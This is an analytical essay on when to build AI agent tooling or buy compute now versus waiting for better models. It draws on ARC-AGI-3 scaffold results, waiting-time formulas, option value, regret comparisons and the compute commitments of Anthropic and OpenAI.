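Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, are strong evidence that scaffolds still matter. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds and published both results on 3 September 2026. The best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

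In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows four of them, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

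| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. With both at high effort, the gap is 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with no reasoning effort, Astra in the Provider Adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

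OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the previous model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth of the output tokens. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

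This is strong evidence that a scaffold can severely limit a model's performance, but much weaker evidence that building an elaborate one helps. The two settings are standard features that OpenAI uses in its own products, and a developer can switch them on without designing anything. The finding fits the studies of coding scaffolds, where three well-connected scaffolds gave similar results and the big gains came from repairing lost memory. Once a model has working tools and can remember what it has done, extra engineering seems to add little to its success rate.

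Better models also raised the Standard score a lot, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage by its own admission, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of the model with that of the scaffold.

This suggests that a team should try the vendor's recommended settings before writing its own memory system. But the preserved reasoning is hidden from the customer and tied to OpenAI's interface, which makes an agent harder to inspect and to move to another supplier. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in recommending this approach.

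### How far the "bitter lesson" supports waiting

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic argument against putting human expertise into AI systems in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later, and statistical methods also won out in speech recognition and computer vision.

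A scaffold that forces an agent to follow a human engineer's steps builds in the kind of knowledge that Sutton argues eventually holds progress back. Fan and colleagues' command-line result is a small example, since agents that were already good at the command line used more resources when given tools designed to help them.

But Sutton accepts that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and most companies work in the short term. He predicts which methods will win, but not when. Someone who had stopped work on Go programs in 1997 would have waited two decades for the better method. He also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, so if compute growth slows, hand-built tools will stay useful for longer. And he chose his examples in hindsight, from fields where the general method had already won.

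His argument doesn't apply to most complementary tools, such as sandboxes and logs, because they contain no theory of how to write software. The bitter lesson is even a reason to build tests, since search and learning need a way to tell success from failure. The rules provide that in chess and Go, but in software somebody has to write the tests.

### What agents still need around them

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand. From late August 2025, Codex wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and several hundred internal users. The team grew from three engineers to seven over that time. They estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

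Progress was slow at first, and Ryan Lopopolo puts this down to the surroundings rather than the model. The agents lacked tools and structure, so the engineers spent their time supplying them:

- **Documentation in the repository.** Agents couldn't see decisions that people had made in chat threads or meetings. The team moved this knowledge into versioned files. One huge instruction file failed, because it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date, so they cut it to a map of about 100 lines that points to the rest.
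- **Rules that a program enforces.** Each part of the product may depend only on certain other parts, and automated checks reject code that breaks the rule. The error messages also tell the agent how to fix the problem.
- **A private copy of the application.** For each change, an agent can start its own instance, operate it through a browser and search its logs and performance data. It can then reproduce a bug and confirm the fix without a person.
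- **Regular cleaning.** Agents copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday clearing up, until they wrote their standards down and set agents to look for violations.

Some of these tools will lose value as models improve. A future model may not need repair instructions in its error messages, and one with a larger context window could handle a longer instruction file. The tests, the isolated copies and the record of decisions should be worth more when agents do more of the work. They also take much less work to build than they used to, since Codex wrote the checks. Because that work is shrinking, a team has some reason to delay building even a tool whose value is rising.

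Most of the list is also good practice for human teams. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software site, describes such scaffolds as an attempt to make explicit what experienced developers bring to a project, and adds that this can only partly succeed. It argues that a good scaffold should direct human input to where it matters most, and need not aim to eliminate it.

The account comes from a company that sells Codex, and it covers a new product with no old code to work around. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect these results without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over several years.

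Anthropic has tried to build infrastructure that can outlast any particular scaffold. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates three parts: a permanent log of everything that happened, the loop that calls the model, and the sandbox where code runs. The engineers compare this to an operating system, whose command for reading a file works on both a 1970s disk and a modern drive. They expect to replace the loop as models change, and want to do so without changing the log or the sandbox.

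The separation helped immediately, which makes it a good example of a design that is useful whether or not progress stays on trend. The service no longer had to prepare a sandbox before the model could start, so the typical wait for a first response fell by about 60%. If a sandbox crashes, the agent can request another and continue from the log.

The engineers also moved passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox so the agent can never read them. This protection doesn't depend on the model being weak. Another common precaution is to give the agent a token with very limited powers, but that works only as long as the agent can't find a harmful use for those powers, which becomes less certain with each new model.

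## When to build now and when to wait

A tool that better models will soon make pointless can still be worth building if it first saves at least as much work as it took to build. Suppose such a tool requires three engineer-months of work and takes two months to build. It then saves half an engineer-month every month until models make it unnecessary, after two more doublings of the time horizon.

If the doubling time is D months, the team gets to use the tool for 2D − 2 months. Its net gain in engineer-months is

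0.5 × (2D − 2) − 3 = D − 4

so the tool breaks even at a doubling time of exactly four months.

| Doubling time | Months in use | Engineer-months saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 months | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 months | 8 | 4 | +1 |
| 7 months | 12 | 6 | +3 |
| Progress stalls | 22 in the first two years | 11 | +8 |

The first row uses the latest pace of progress, which Faisal reports from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. At that pace, the team loses a little. At any pace, it can't lose more than the three engineer-months it put in. If progress stalls, the team gains eight engineer-months within two years and keeps gaining after that.

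The number of doublings it takes for models to outgrow the tool affects the result more than the doubling time does. With a doubling time of four months, the team loses two engineer-months if models outgrow the tool after one doubling and gains two if it takes three. Misjudging that number by one therefore changes the result about five times as much as the difference between doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months.

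The decision also depends on what the team needs the tool for. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the horizon at 80% success was doubling only every 19 months, by a rough estimate. At that rate, a tool that makes agents reliable enough to leave unchecked could stay useful for three years.

A tool can also save more time than it took to build and still be a poor use of time. In *The wAIt equation*, the developer xendo describes friends at a big technology company who spent 2026 on agent tooling that went out of date almost at once, and who delivered nothing to customers. Colleagues who kept working on their products still benefited from every new model. This is one person's anecdote with no figures, but it suggests that planners should also consider what else the engineers could have built, which the table leaves out.

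The result is very different for a complementary tool, such as a test suite. Suppose it takes the same effort and time to build and initially saves as much, but the monthly saving grows by half each time the horizon doubles. In its first year of use, it saves 6 engineer-months if progress stalls, about 10 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 16 if it doubles every 3.6 months. In every case it saves more effort than it took to build, and the net saving is larger the faster models improve.

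Such a tool is getting easier to build, but that is only a weak reason to wait here. Even if agents could build it eight months from now without any engineer time, a team that waited would avoid three engineer-months of building and lose about eight engineer-months of savings at the 3.6-month pace. Waiting makes more sense for a team that runs few agents today and would save very little at first. As a rule, a complementary tool is worth building once having it a month earlier would save more engineer time than waiting another month would cut from the build.

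### A rule for how long to wait

Some jobs take so long that you would finish sooner by waiting for better equipment before starting. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) shows when this is true, and its mathematics is sound.

Suppose a job would take L months at today's speed, and the speed available to someone who starts later doubles every D months. If you wait w months and then start, you finish at month

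w + L × 2^(−w/D)

The first term grows by one for each month of waiting. The second shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly. You finish soonest at the point where one more month of waiting takes exactly one month off the job. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = D × log2(L × ln 2 / D)

If the best wait comes out negative, it is better to start now. This happens whenever the job would take less than D/ln 2 months today, or about 1.44 doubling times. A longer job takes exactly D/ln 2 months after the best wait, however long it would have taken today.

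Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months, so only calculations longer than 26 months were worth delaying. Even then, someone with a 41-month calculation who waited a year to buy a faster computer would save only a little over three months.

With a doubling time of four months, the threshold falls to under six months. A two-year job then finishes soonest, at month 14, if the builder waits 8.2 months before starting. The table shows how this changes with the doubling time. Its last column is for a builder who starts at once and can switch to better models along the way.

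| Speed doubles every | Best wait | Finish after waiting | Finish if starting now and switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7.9 months | month 13.1 | month 9.0 |
| 4 months | 8.2 months | month 14.0 | month 9.5 |
| 7 months | 8.7 months | month 18.8 | month 12.3 |
| 12 months | 5.7 months | month 23.0 | month 15.1 |

For a two-year job, the best wait is almost the same whether the doubling time is 3.6, 4 or 7 months. When progress is slower, each month of waiting saves less time, but waiting keeps bringing the finish date forward for longer. So a team doesn't need to know which of these trends is right to decide how long to wait. A slightly wrong wait also makes little difference. With a four-month doubling time, the team finishes in month 16 if it waits four months and in month 15 if it waits twelve.

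It does matter whether progress continues at all. If it stalls on the day the team starts waiting, the job finishes at month 32 instead of month 24. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation, applies the same reasoning to Moore's law and adds that the law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

The rule also depends on project speed, which doesn't necessarily double when the time horizon does. If the horizon had to double twice for speed to double once, and it doubled every 3.6 months, then D, the time it takes speed to double, would be 7.2 months. No job shorter than about ten months would be worth delaying.

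### Builders can usually switch midway

The best-known version of this calculation is about space travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when to leave for Barnard's Star, about six light years away, if a faster ship might overtake you on the way. He assumed that travel speeds grow by 1.4% a year. The shortest total time, including the wait, is then 712 years, according to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*. The travellers risk being overtaken because, as Kennedy (2013) put it, their technology stays the same once they leave.

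A software team can change models during the project. One reader of One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* made this point in a comment, adding that a team takes its data, its evaluations and its understanding of the problem with it when it switches. If the speed of work at month t is 2^(t/D), the work done by month T is the area under that curve, and setting it equal to L gives

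T = D × log2(1 + L × ln 2 / D)

For a two-year job and a doubling time of four months, that is month 9.5, compared with month 14 for the builder who waits.

A team that starts early and then switches will finish at least as soon as a team that waits. When the waiting team starts, the early team has already done some of the work, and from then on it works at least as fast. At worst, the early team has to throw away all its work and is level with the team that waited.

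The early team does spend more. If the team that waits 8.2 months can also switch models later, it finishes at month 12.2 after four months of work, while the early team works for 9.5 months. Waiting therefore saves about 5.5 months of the team's pay and delivers the product 2.75 months later. If having the product a month sooner is worth more than two months of the team's pay, the team should start now. Waiting saves this money only if the engineers have other useful work to do.

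Most projects include work that better models won't speed up, such as talking to users or agreeing on a specification. Suppose this makes up six of a project's 24 months of work. A team that waits and then does everything can't finish before about month 18. A team that does the human part first loses no time waiting for better models. If it starts the other 18 months of work with the models available at month 6, it finishes at about month 12, even if it never switches to newer ones.

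Some choices do stay fixed. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses similar reasoning to estimate how long a company should spend training a single AI model while chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow. It puts the limit at 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the company can add new chips partway through, because it then no longer has to delay the start to benefit from a growing budget. Very long runs still aren't worthwhile, because the training method might still be fixed from the first day. Counting only better chips and algorithms, the paper's limit was 14 or 15 months, which Epoch AI has since cut to about nine because algorithms have improved faster.

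A team that uses coding agents can usually change the model easily, but changing a data format, a programming language or a memory system tied to one supplier is much harder. The waiting rule is a reasonable guide for the parts that are hard to change, but a poor one for the rest of the project.

Developers don't seem to follow the rule. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* looked at 95 training runs and found that the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Some researchers said that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. The post also says the theory might not apply because new chips come out only every year or two, so a short delay usually gains nothing, and because chips keep their value after the run is over.

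Both reasons carry over to coding agents. Models also improve in jumps, so it can make sense to wait three weeks for an expected release, but waiting two months when no release is expected may bring no improvement. A test suite written for one project also remains useful when the project ends.

### Why uncertainty can favour delay

So far, the only reason to wait has been that models will improve. Builders will also know more later, which can justify waiting even when a project looks profitable today.

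Suppose a company could spend 10 engineer-months reorganising its code so that agents can work on it unsupervised. The work would be worth 16 engineer-months if agents soon become reliable enough and 6 if they don't, and the company thinks both are equally likely. The expected value is 11 engineer-months, so building now has an average net gain of 1.

Now suppose the company will know after six months which case it is in, and that waiting reduces the benefit by one engineer-month. It then builds only in the good case, where it gains 5 engineer-months. The good case happens half the time, so waiting gains 2.5 on average. The extra 1.5 over building now is the option value, which is the gain from postponing the decision until the company knows more.

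The option has value only because the company can't get its 10 engineer-months back. If it could undo the work and recover them all, building now would gain 3 on average, which is better than waiting. The option also has value only if the new information could change the decision. If the project were worth 11 even in the bad case, the company would build either way, and waiting would only lose the benefits of the first six months.

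McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated the size of this effect when a project's value changes continuously and unpredictably. Their 1982 working paper opens with a proposed canal through the Everglades. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the wetland once the canal exists, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before it starts digging.

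To find the margin, let V be the value of the project if you build it today and F its cost. V grows at an average rate α and fluctuates with a yearly standard deviation σ, and r is the interest rate. You should build when V/F reaches

ε / (ε − 1)

where ε is the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

With an interest rate of 2%, a standard deviation of 14% and no expected growth in V, ε is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

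That result is a poor guide to most agent tools because it describes a project that loses only about 2% of its value if you put it off for a year, and few gap-filling tools lose value that slowly. McDonald and Siegel found that the required ratio falls to 1.2 if the project's value shrinks by 5% a year and to 1.04 if it shrinks by 25%. Greater uncertainty raises the ratio again, but not by much. For a tool whose value halves every year, with a standard deviation of 50% and an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives about 1.2.

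A team can build a gap-filling tool as soon as the expected savings are well above its cost. If they aren't, the team should usually drop the idea rather than wait, because the tool is worth less every month. The option value of waiting matters much more for projects that are expensive, hard to reverse and useful for many years.

### When starting early is worth more

In the example of the reorganised code, the company learned the answer just by waiting. It can learn from public news how good the next models are, but not how well they'll handle its own code. If the company can learn something only by trying, it will be just as uncertain after waiting six months.

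The company would do better to run a trial. Suppose reorganising one small part of the code takes an extra engineer-month and quickly shows whether the good case holds. The company then goes ahead only if it does, and gains 2 on average, compared with 1 for committing to the whole project now.

Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, spent several years with his team at Wharton building games and simulations for teaching business skills, including toolkits that made the games easier to write. He also worked with a board game designer on a game that helped teams come up with ideas. After GPT-4 arrived, he could generate a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes and use prompts to build much of what had needed custom software. He concluded that he could have waited. But he also thinks he could never have made the new tools without the years spent learning how such games work, and he warns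 that people who put everything off miss that learning.

A team that builds mainly to learn should build a rough version that it expects to throw away. Most of the lessons come from getting something into use, so the team will learn nearly as much from a rough version as from a polished one.

Competition is another reason to hurry. McDonald and Siegel considered an innovator whose idea becomes worthless because a rival brings out something better during the wait. Their model accounts for this risk by increasing the interest rate by the yearly rate at which it might happen. With a rate of 0.2, or nearly one chance in five each year, the required ratio in the earlier 2% example drops from 2 to about 1.24.

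The same threat also makes the project less valuable, since the rival could appear after launch. For agent tools, the rival is often the company that makes the model. The threat is a good reason to decide quickly, but the decision may well be not to build. Launching first helps most when it brings a lasting advantage, such as customers who stay or data that nobody else has.

### Comparing the regrets

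A team that can't reliably estimate the odds of each scenario can still ask how badly each choice could turn out. The regret of a choice is how much less it gains than the best choice would have gained in the same scenario.

Take the gap-filling tool from the start of this section and give the team three choices:

- **Build now.** The full tool costs three engineer-months and saves half an engineer-month every month from month 2.
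- **Build small.** A simpler version costs one engineer-month and saves 0.3 every month from month 1. If progress turns out to have stalled, the team spends another two engineer-months to complete the tool.
- **Wait.** The team builds nothing for eight months, and then builds the full tool only if progress has stalled.

A complete stall would stand out after eight months, because a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown more than fourfold by then. In the faster scenario, the doubling time halves to 1.8 months. The table counts two years of savings and shows each choice's regret in engineer-months, with its net gain in brackets.

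| Choice | Progress stalls | On trend | Faster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 (+8) | 1.3 (−0.4) | 2.2 (−2.2) | 2.2 |
| Build small | 1.3 (+6.7) | 0 (+0.9) | 0.2 (−0.2) | 1.3 |
| Wait | 4 (+4) | 0.9 (0) | 0 (0) | 4 |

Building small is the best choice in only one of the three scenarios, but it is never far from the best because it provides 60% of the saving for a third of the cost. For a tool whose small version saved less than 0.2 engineer-months a month, building the full version now would have the smaller worst-case loss.

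Waiting has the largest regret, because a team that waits for better models and doesn't get them goes without the tool for ten months, including the time it then spends building it.

The usual objection to comparing regrets is that it ignores how likely each scenario is. A team that was certain progress wouldn't stall could ignore the first column, but it would still have to be about 80% sure of the faster scenario before waiting beat building small.

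Building the complementary tool now beats waiting eight months in all three scenarios, because the savings lost during the wait would exceed any reduction in the build cost.

### Planning for something other than the likeliest future

A planning assumption is the view of future capability that a builder bases decisions on. Using the scenario that seems most likely as the assumption can lead to the wrong decision when the stakes differ between scenarios.

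Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that progress stays on trend and a 10% chance that it stalls. If the team plans only for the trend, it will reject the full gap-filling tool, which loses 0.4 engineer-months in that case. But the tool gains 8 if progress stalls, so on average building it gains

0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 8 = 0.44

engineer-months. Building is better than never building, even though the team will probably lose by it. Waiting eight months to see gains about 0.4 on average, almost the same, and the small version does better than either, at about 1.4.

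The same reasoning can favour planning for faster progress than you expect. Suppose a permission system takes two engineer-months to build and will help only if agents become good enough this year to work alone on the company's servers. If they do, it will prevent mistakes that would take 30 engineer-months to fix. The system is worth building if the chance of that is above one in 15, so it can be worth building even if the company expects agents to need supervision all year.

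A team can use different assumptions about progress for different things it builds. It can write access rules for much more capable agents than it expects, and still patch a problem with today's model as if no better one were coming, as long as the patch takes only an afternoon.

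## Large commitments, and plans that change with the evidence

Companies buy computing capacity a year or more before they know how much work agents will be able to do, or how much of it customers will pay for. They can't discard a data centre as easily as a tool built in an afternoon, so a wrong planning assumption costs more for computing capacity than for anything else they plan.

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the models that run on this capacity will handle tasks 10 to 32 times as long as today's. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will be 3 to 6 times as long. A buyer who knew the right rate would still have to guess how much extra demand the longer tasks would bring.

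### Why Anthropic doesn't buy for its fastest forecast

Amodei explained his reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year and had reached about $10 billion a year. Two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, he would have to order enough compute for that level almost immediately. But he said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. So he buys enough for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepts some risk that demand will exceed what Anthropic can serve.

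The $800 billion example is extreme because it assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei uses a simplified model in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company that expected $1 trillion of revenue would buy $667 billion of compute, and could pay for it even if revenue fell a third short. His conclusion still holds, because revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

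In the short run, Anthropic had bought too little computing power. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that it was running out by late 2025 and had to limit free use and raise some prices. By April, frequent outages were pushing some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew (2026). Revenue was growing even faster than tenfold a year. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a yearly pace of about $67 billion. Tenfold annual growth from January would have brought the yearly pace to about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter.

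Amodei was probably still right not to buy compute on the assumption that revenue would reach $1 trillion. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and if it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about $520 billion a year by the end of 2027. A company that had ordered $667 billion of compute would be in serious trouble, even after a first year that beat its most optimistic forecast.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up for

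Anthropic responded to the shortage with a run of deals. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These payments run until 2045, whereas the trillion that Amodei had refused to buy was for a single year. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). It could cover that year's payments twice over, so a forecast that turned out too high would hurt it in later years.

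CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of the commitments it had listed by September or must pay for them even if it doesn't use the capacity. The largest exception is a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's contract with the cloud company Nscale protects Anthropic against late delivery, because Nscale can bill only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

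Anthropic's own customers have made much weaker commitments. According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, many can cut their spending at any time, and five of them provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI has taken more risk. It struck data centre and chip deals worth over $1 trillion in 2025, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms’ ‘YOLO’ Spending* (2025). In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of $600 billion, but by July the figure was $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In the July plan, OpenAI projects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, which would not cover compute alone. It also projects a total cash burn of $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive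 $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). If revenue were 20% lower and costs stayed the same, the burn would be about $446 billion.

OpenAI's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Early in 2025, the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. By that autumn the forecast was $17 billion, and by early 2026 it was $25 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The latest forecast is $45 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 rose from $62 billion to $105 billion over the same year, so weak demand doesn't seem to be the cause. Higher demand can even worsen the cash position for a while. In 2025, demand exceeded expectations, OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice,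 and its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%.

### How much to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, can't return the ones left over, and loses sales if she runs out. Let c be the cost of a unit and p the price she sells it for. One more unit costs c for certain but earns p only if demand is high enough to use it. She should therefore keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one has fallen to c/p. That means ordering up to the demand level whose cumulative probability is

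(p − c) / p

With a price of 10 and a cost of 6, this gives 0.4, so she orders the 40th percentile of demand. She orders less than the median because she loses 6 on each unsold unit but only 4 on each missed sale.

Suppose a company's median forecast is that demand for its agents will grow sevenfold before new capacity arrives. If the natural logarithm of growth has a standard deviation of 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that demand will reach between 4 and 12 times today's level. The 40th percentile is about 6.2 times today's demand. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it falls to about 5.4 times.

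This version assumes that the company can't resell spare capacity and that a shortage costs nothing beyond the missed sale. To relax these assumptions, let S be the total loss from being one unit short and E the loss from having one unit too many. The right percentile is S / (S + E).

| Situation | S | E | Percentile | Order if standard deviation is 0.5 | Order if 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capacity available at short notice for 8 | 2 | 6 | 25th | 5.0 times | 3.6 times |
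| Basic rule | 4 | 6 | 40th | 6.2 times | 5.4 times |
| Spare capacity resells for 3 | 4 | 3 | 57th | 7.7 times | 8.4 times |
| Each missed sale also loses 5 in later profit | 9 | 6 | 60th | 7.9 times | 9.0 times |
| Resale and lost customers | 9 | 3 | 75th | 9.8 times | 13.7 times |

The best order changes a lot if missed sales lose customers for good. In this example, the company should order for the median if each missed sale also loses it only 2 in later profit, half of what it would have earned on the sale itself. If the loss is larger, the company should order for a percentile above 50, and greater uncertainty then raises the best order instead of reducing it, as it does below 50.

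Reselling spare capacity is less dependable. A ratings analyst quoted by UA.News points out that Google's TPU chips, which make up much of Anthropic's order, are harder to lease out than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. An AI developer can instead give spare capacity to its researchers. Amodei expects this to happen whenever demand is lower than expected, but he also expects each extra dollar of research compute to be worth less than the last. Planning to buy extra capacity at short notice is also a poor safeguard, since a shortage tends to affect every buyer at once.

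A developer's margin is also hard to determine. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, which would justify ordering for the 85th percentile of its forecast. But its total compute bill was 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and if research has to grow along with revenue, the right percentile is nearer the 45th. Anthropic could therefore reasonably order well above or slightly below its median forecast, depending on whether it counts research compute when calculating its margin.

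The rule maximises average profit, which suits someone who buys newspapers every day but is much less suitable for a company that places a few enormous orders. With the order in the bottom right of the table, the company loses money about 43% of the time. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should order less, which is essentially Amodei's argument.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

To use the newsvendor rule, a buyer needs a probability for each level of demand. Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor at Santa Clara University, told CNBC that many customers don't know how much computing power they will need next year, many suppliers don't know how many chips to order, and manufacturers don't know how many to make (reported in finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf*, 2026). Planning researchers call this deep uncertainty, which *Coping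 with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines as a situation where the people involved don't know or can't agree on how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how likely the inputs are.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for these situations. Planners run a candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures without deciding how likely each one is, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what would make the plan fail. The planners then look for the conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again.

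A small version needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose a vendor offers a company 30% off its list price for committing to a fixed amount of agent use every month. Otherwise the company pays list price for whatever it uses, and list prices will probably fall. The table shows how much of the commitment the company has to use for the contract to save money. The price declines are Zhu's estimates for a single model and for the whole market, and the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

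| Fall in list price per year | Three-month contract | One-year contract | Two-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 times | 71% | 72% | 75% |
| 1.7 times | 75% | 90% | never pays |
| 5 times | 85% | never pays | never pays |

The three-month contract saves money in every row if the company uses at least 85% of it. The two-year contract doesn't save money in two of the three rows, even if the company uses all of it. A vendor would have to offer 38% off to make it worthwhile in the middle row and 70% off in the last. The company can therefore prefer the three-month contract without knowing which row is right, but it would need a good reason to believe the top row before signing the two-year contract.

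Recent prices are closer to the last row. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that token prices fell nearly 60% between May and November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). But she also said that customers who renewed multiyear rentals of older Nvidia chips were paying up to twice their original rate. So in 2026, short contracts were good for companies that paid for agents by the token but bad for companies that rented chips.

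Robust decision making can only find weaknesses that appear in the simulated futures. For example, the table above covers prices and usage, so it can't show what would happen if the vendor withdrew the model.

### Plans in stages

Planners can also decide in advance when they will change course. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, drew up a long-term water plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands in this way. Each measure works only up to a certain point, which they call an adaptation tipping point. A sea wall, for instance, is enough until the sea has risen by a certain amount. Planners draw the measures as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one line to another. The finished plan contains actions to take now, options for later, and signals that show when to take up those options (Haasnoot, Warren and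 Kwakkel, 2019, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*).

People who disagree about the speed of progress can still agree on a tipping point, because it is a condition rather than a date. Suppose a company's engineers can review 40 agent-written changes a day, and agents now produce 10. Agents will reach that limit after two doublings, and beyond that the engineers can't review everything by hand. Two doublings take about seven months if output doubles every 3.6 months, and 14 months if it doubles every seven.

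The company also has to allow for preparation time. If setting up automated review takes four months, it can't wait to start until agents produce 40 changes a day. At the faster rate, output grows 2.2-fold in four months, so the company should start when agents produce about 18 changes a day. If output grows more slowly, the new system will be ready early, which does little harm.

An organisation that relies on coding agents can follow the same approach. It might start with agents in one or two teams, pay for what they use, and set aside some of its own tasks for testing the agents. If that works, it can give agents to more teams on contracts of a few months. It should reserve capacity or rent its own chips only after its usage has been steady enough to predict. Uber's experience shows why the early stages matter. finanzen.at reports that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April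 because its roughly 5,000 engineers took up Claude Code so quickly. It later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Comparing spending with the budget each month would probably have revealed the problem well before the money ran out.

The organisation should be able to change models at every stage. It can send all its requests through one interface, keep its tests and documentation in formats that any vendor's agent can read, and occasionally run its saved tasks on a second vendor's model. Some differences will remain, since the best scaffold depends on the model. A second vendor is also useful when the first is short of computing capacity. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for most paying customers once it had extra capacity from SpaceX, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026). How much work those customers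 could do with Claude Code had therefore depended partly on a deal they had no say in.

Committing in stages can mean paying more or waiting longer. Anthropic pays more per unit when it buys compute at short notice, and a small customer without a reservation may have to wait when capacity is scarce. Staging also protects only a party that can stop partway through. Epoch AI reports that lenders financing one of Anthropic's chip purchases will release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, but Anthropic can't cancel its leases unless one side defaults.

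### Signposts

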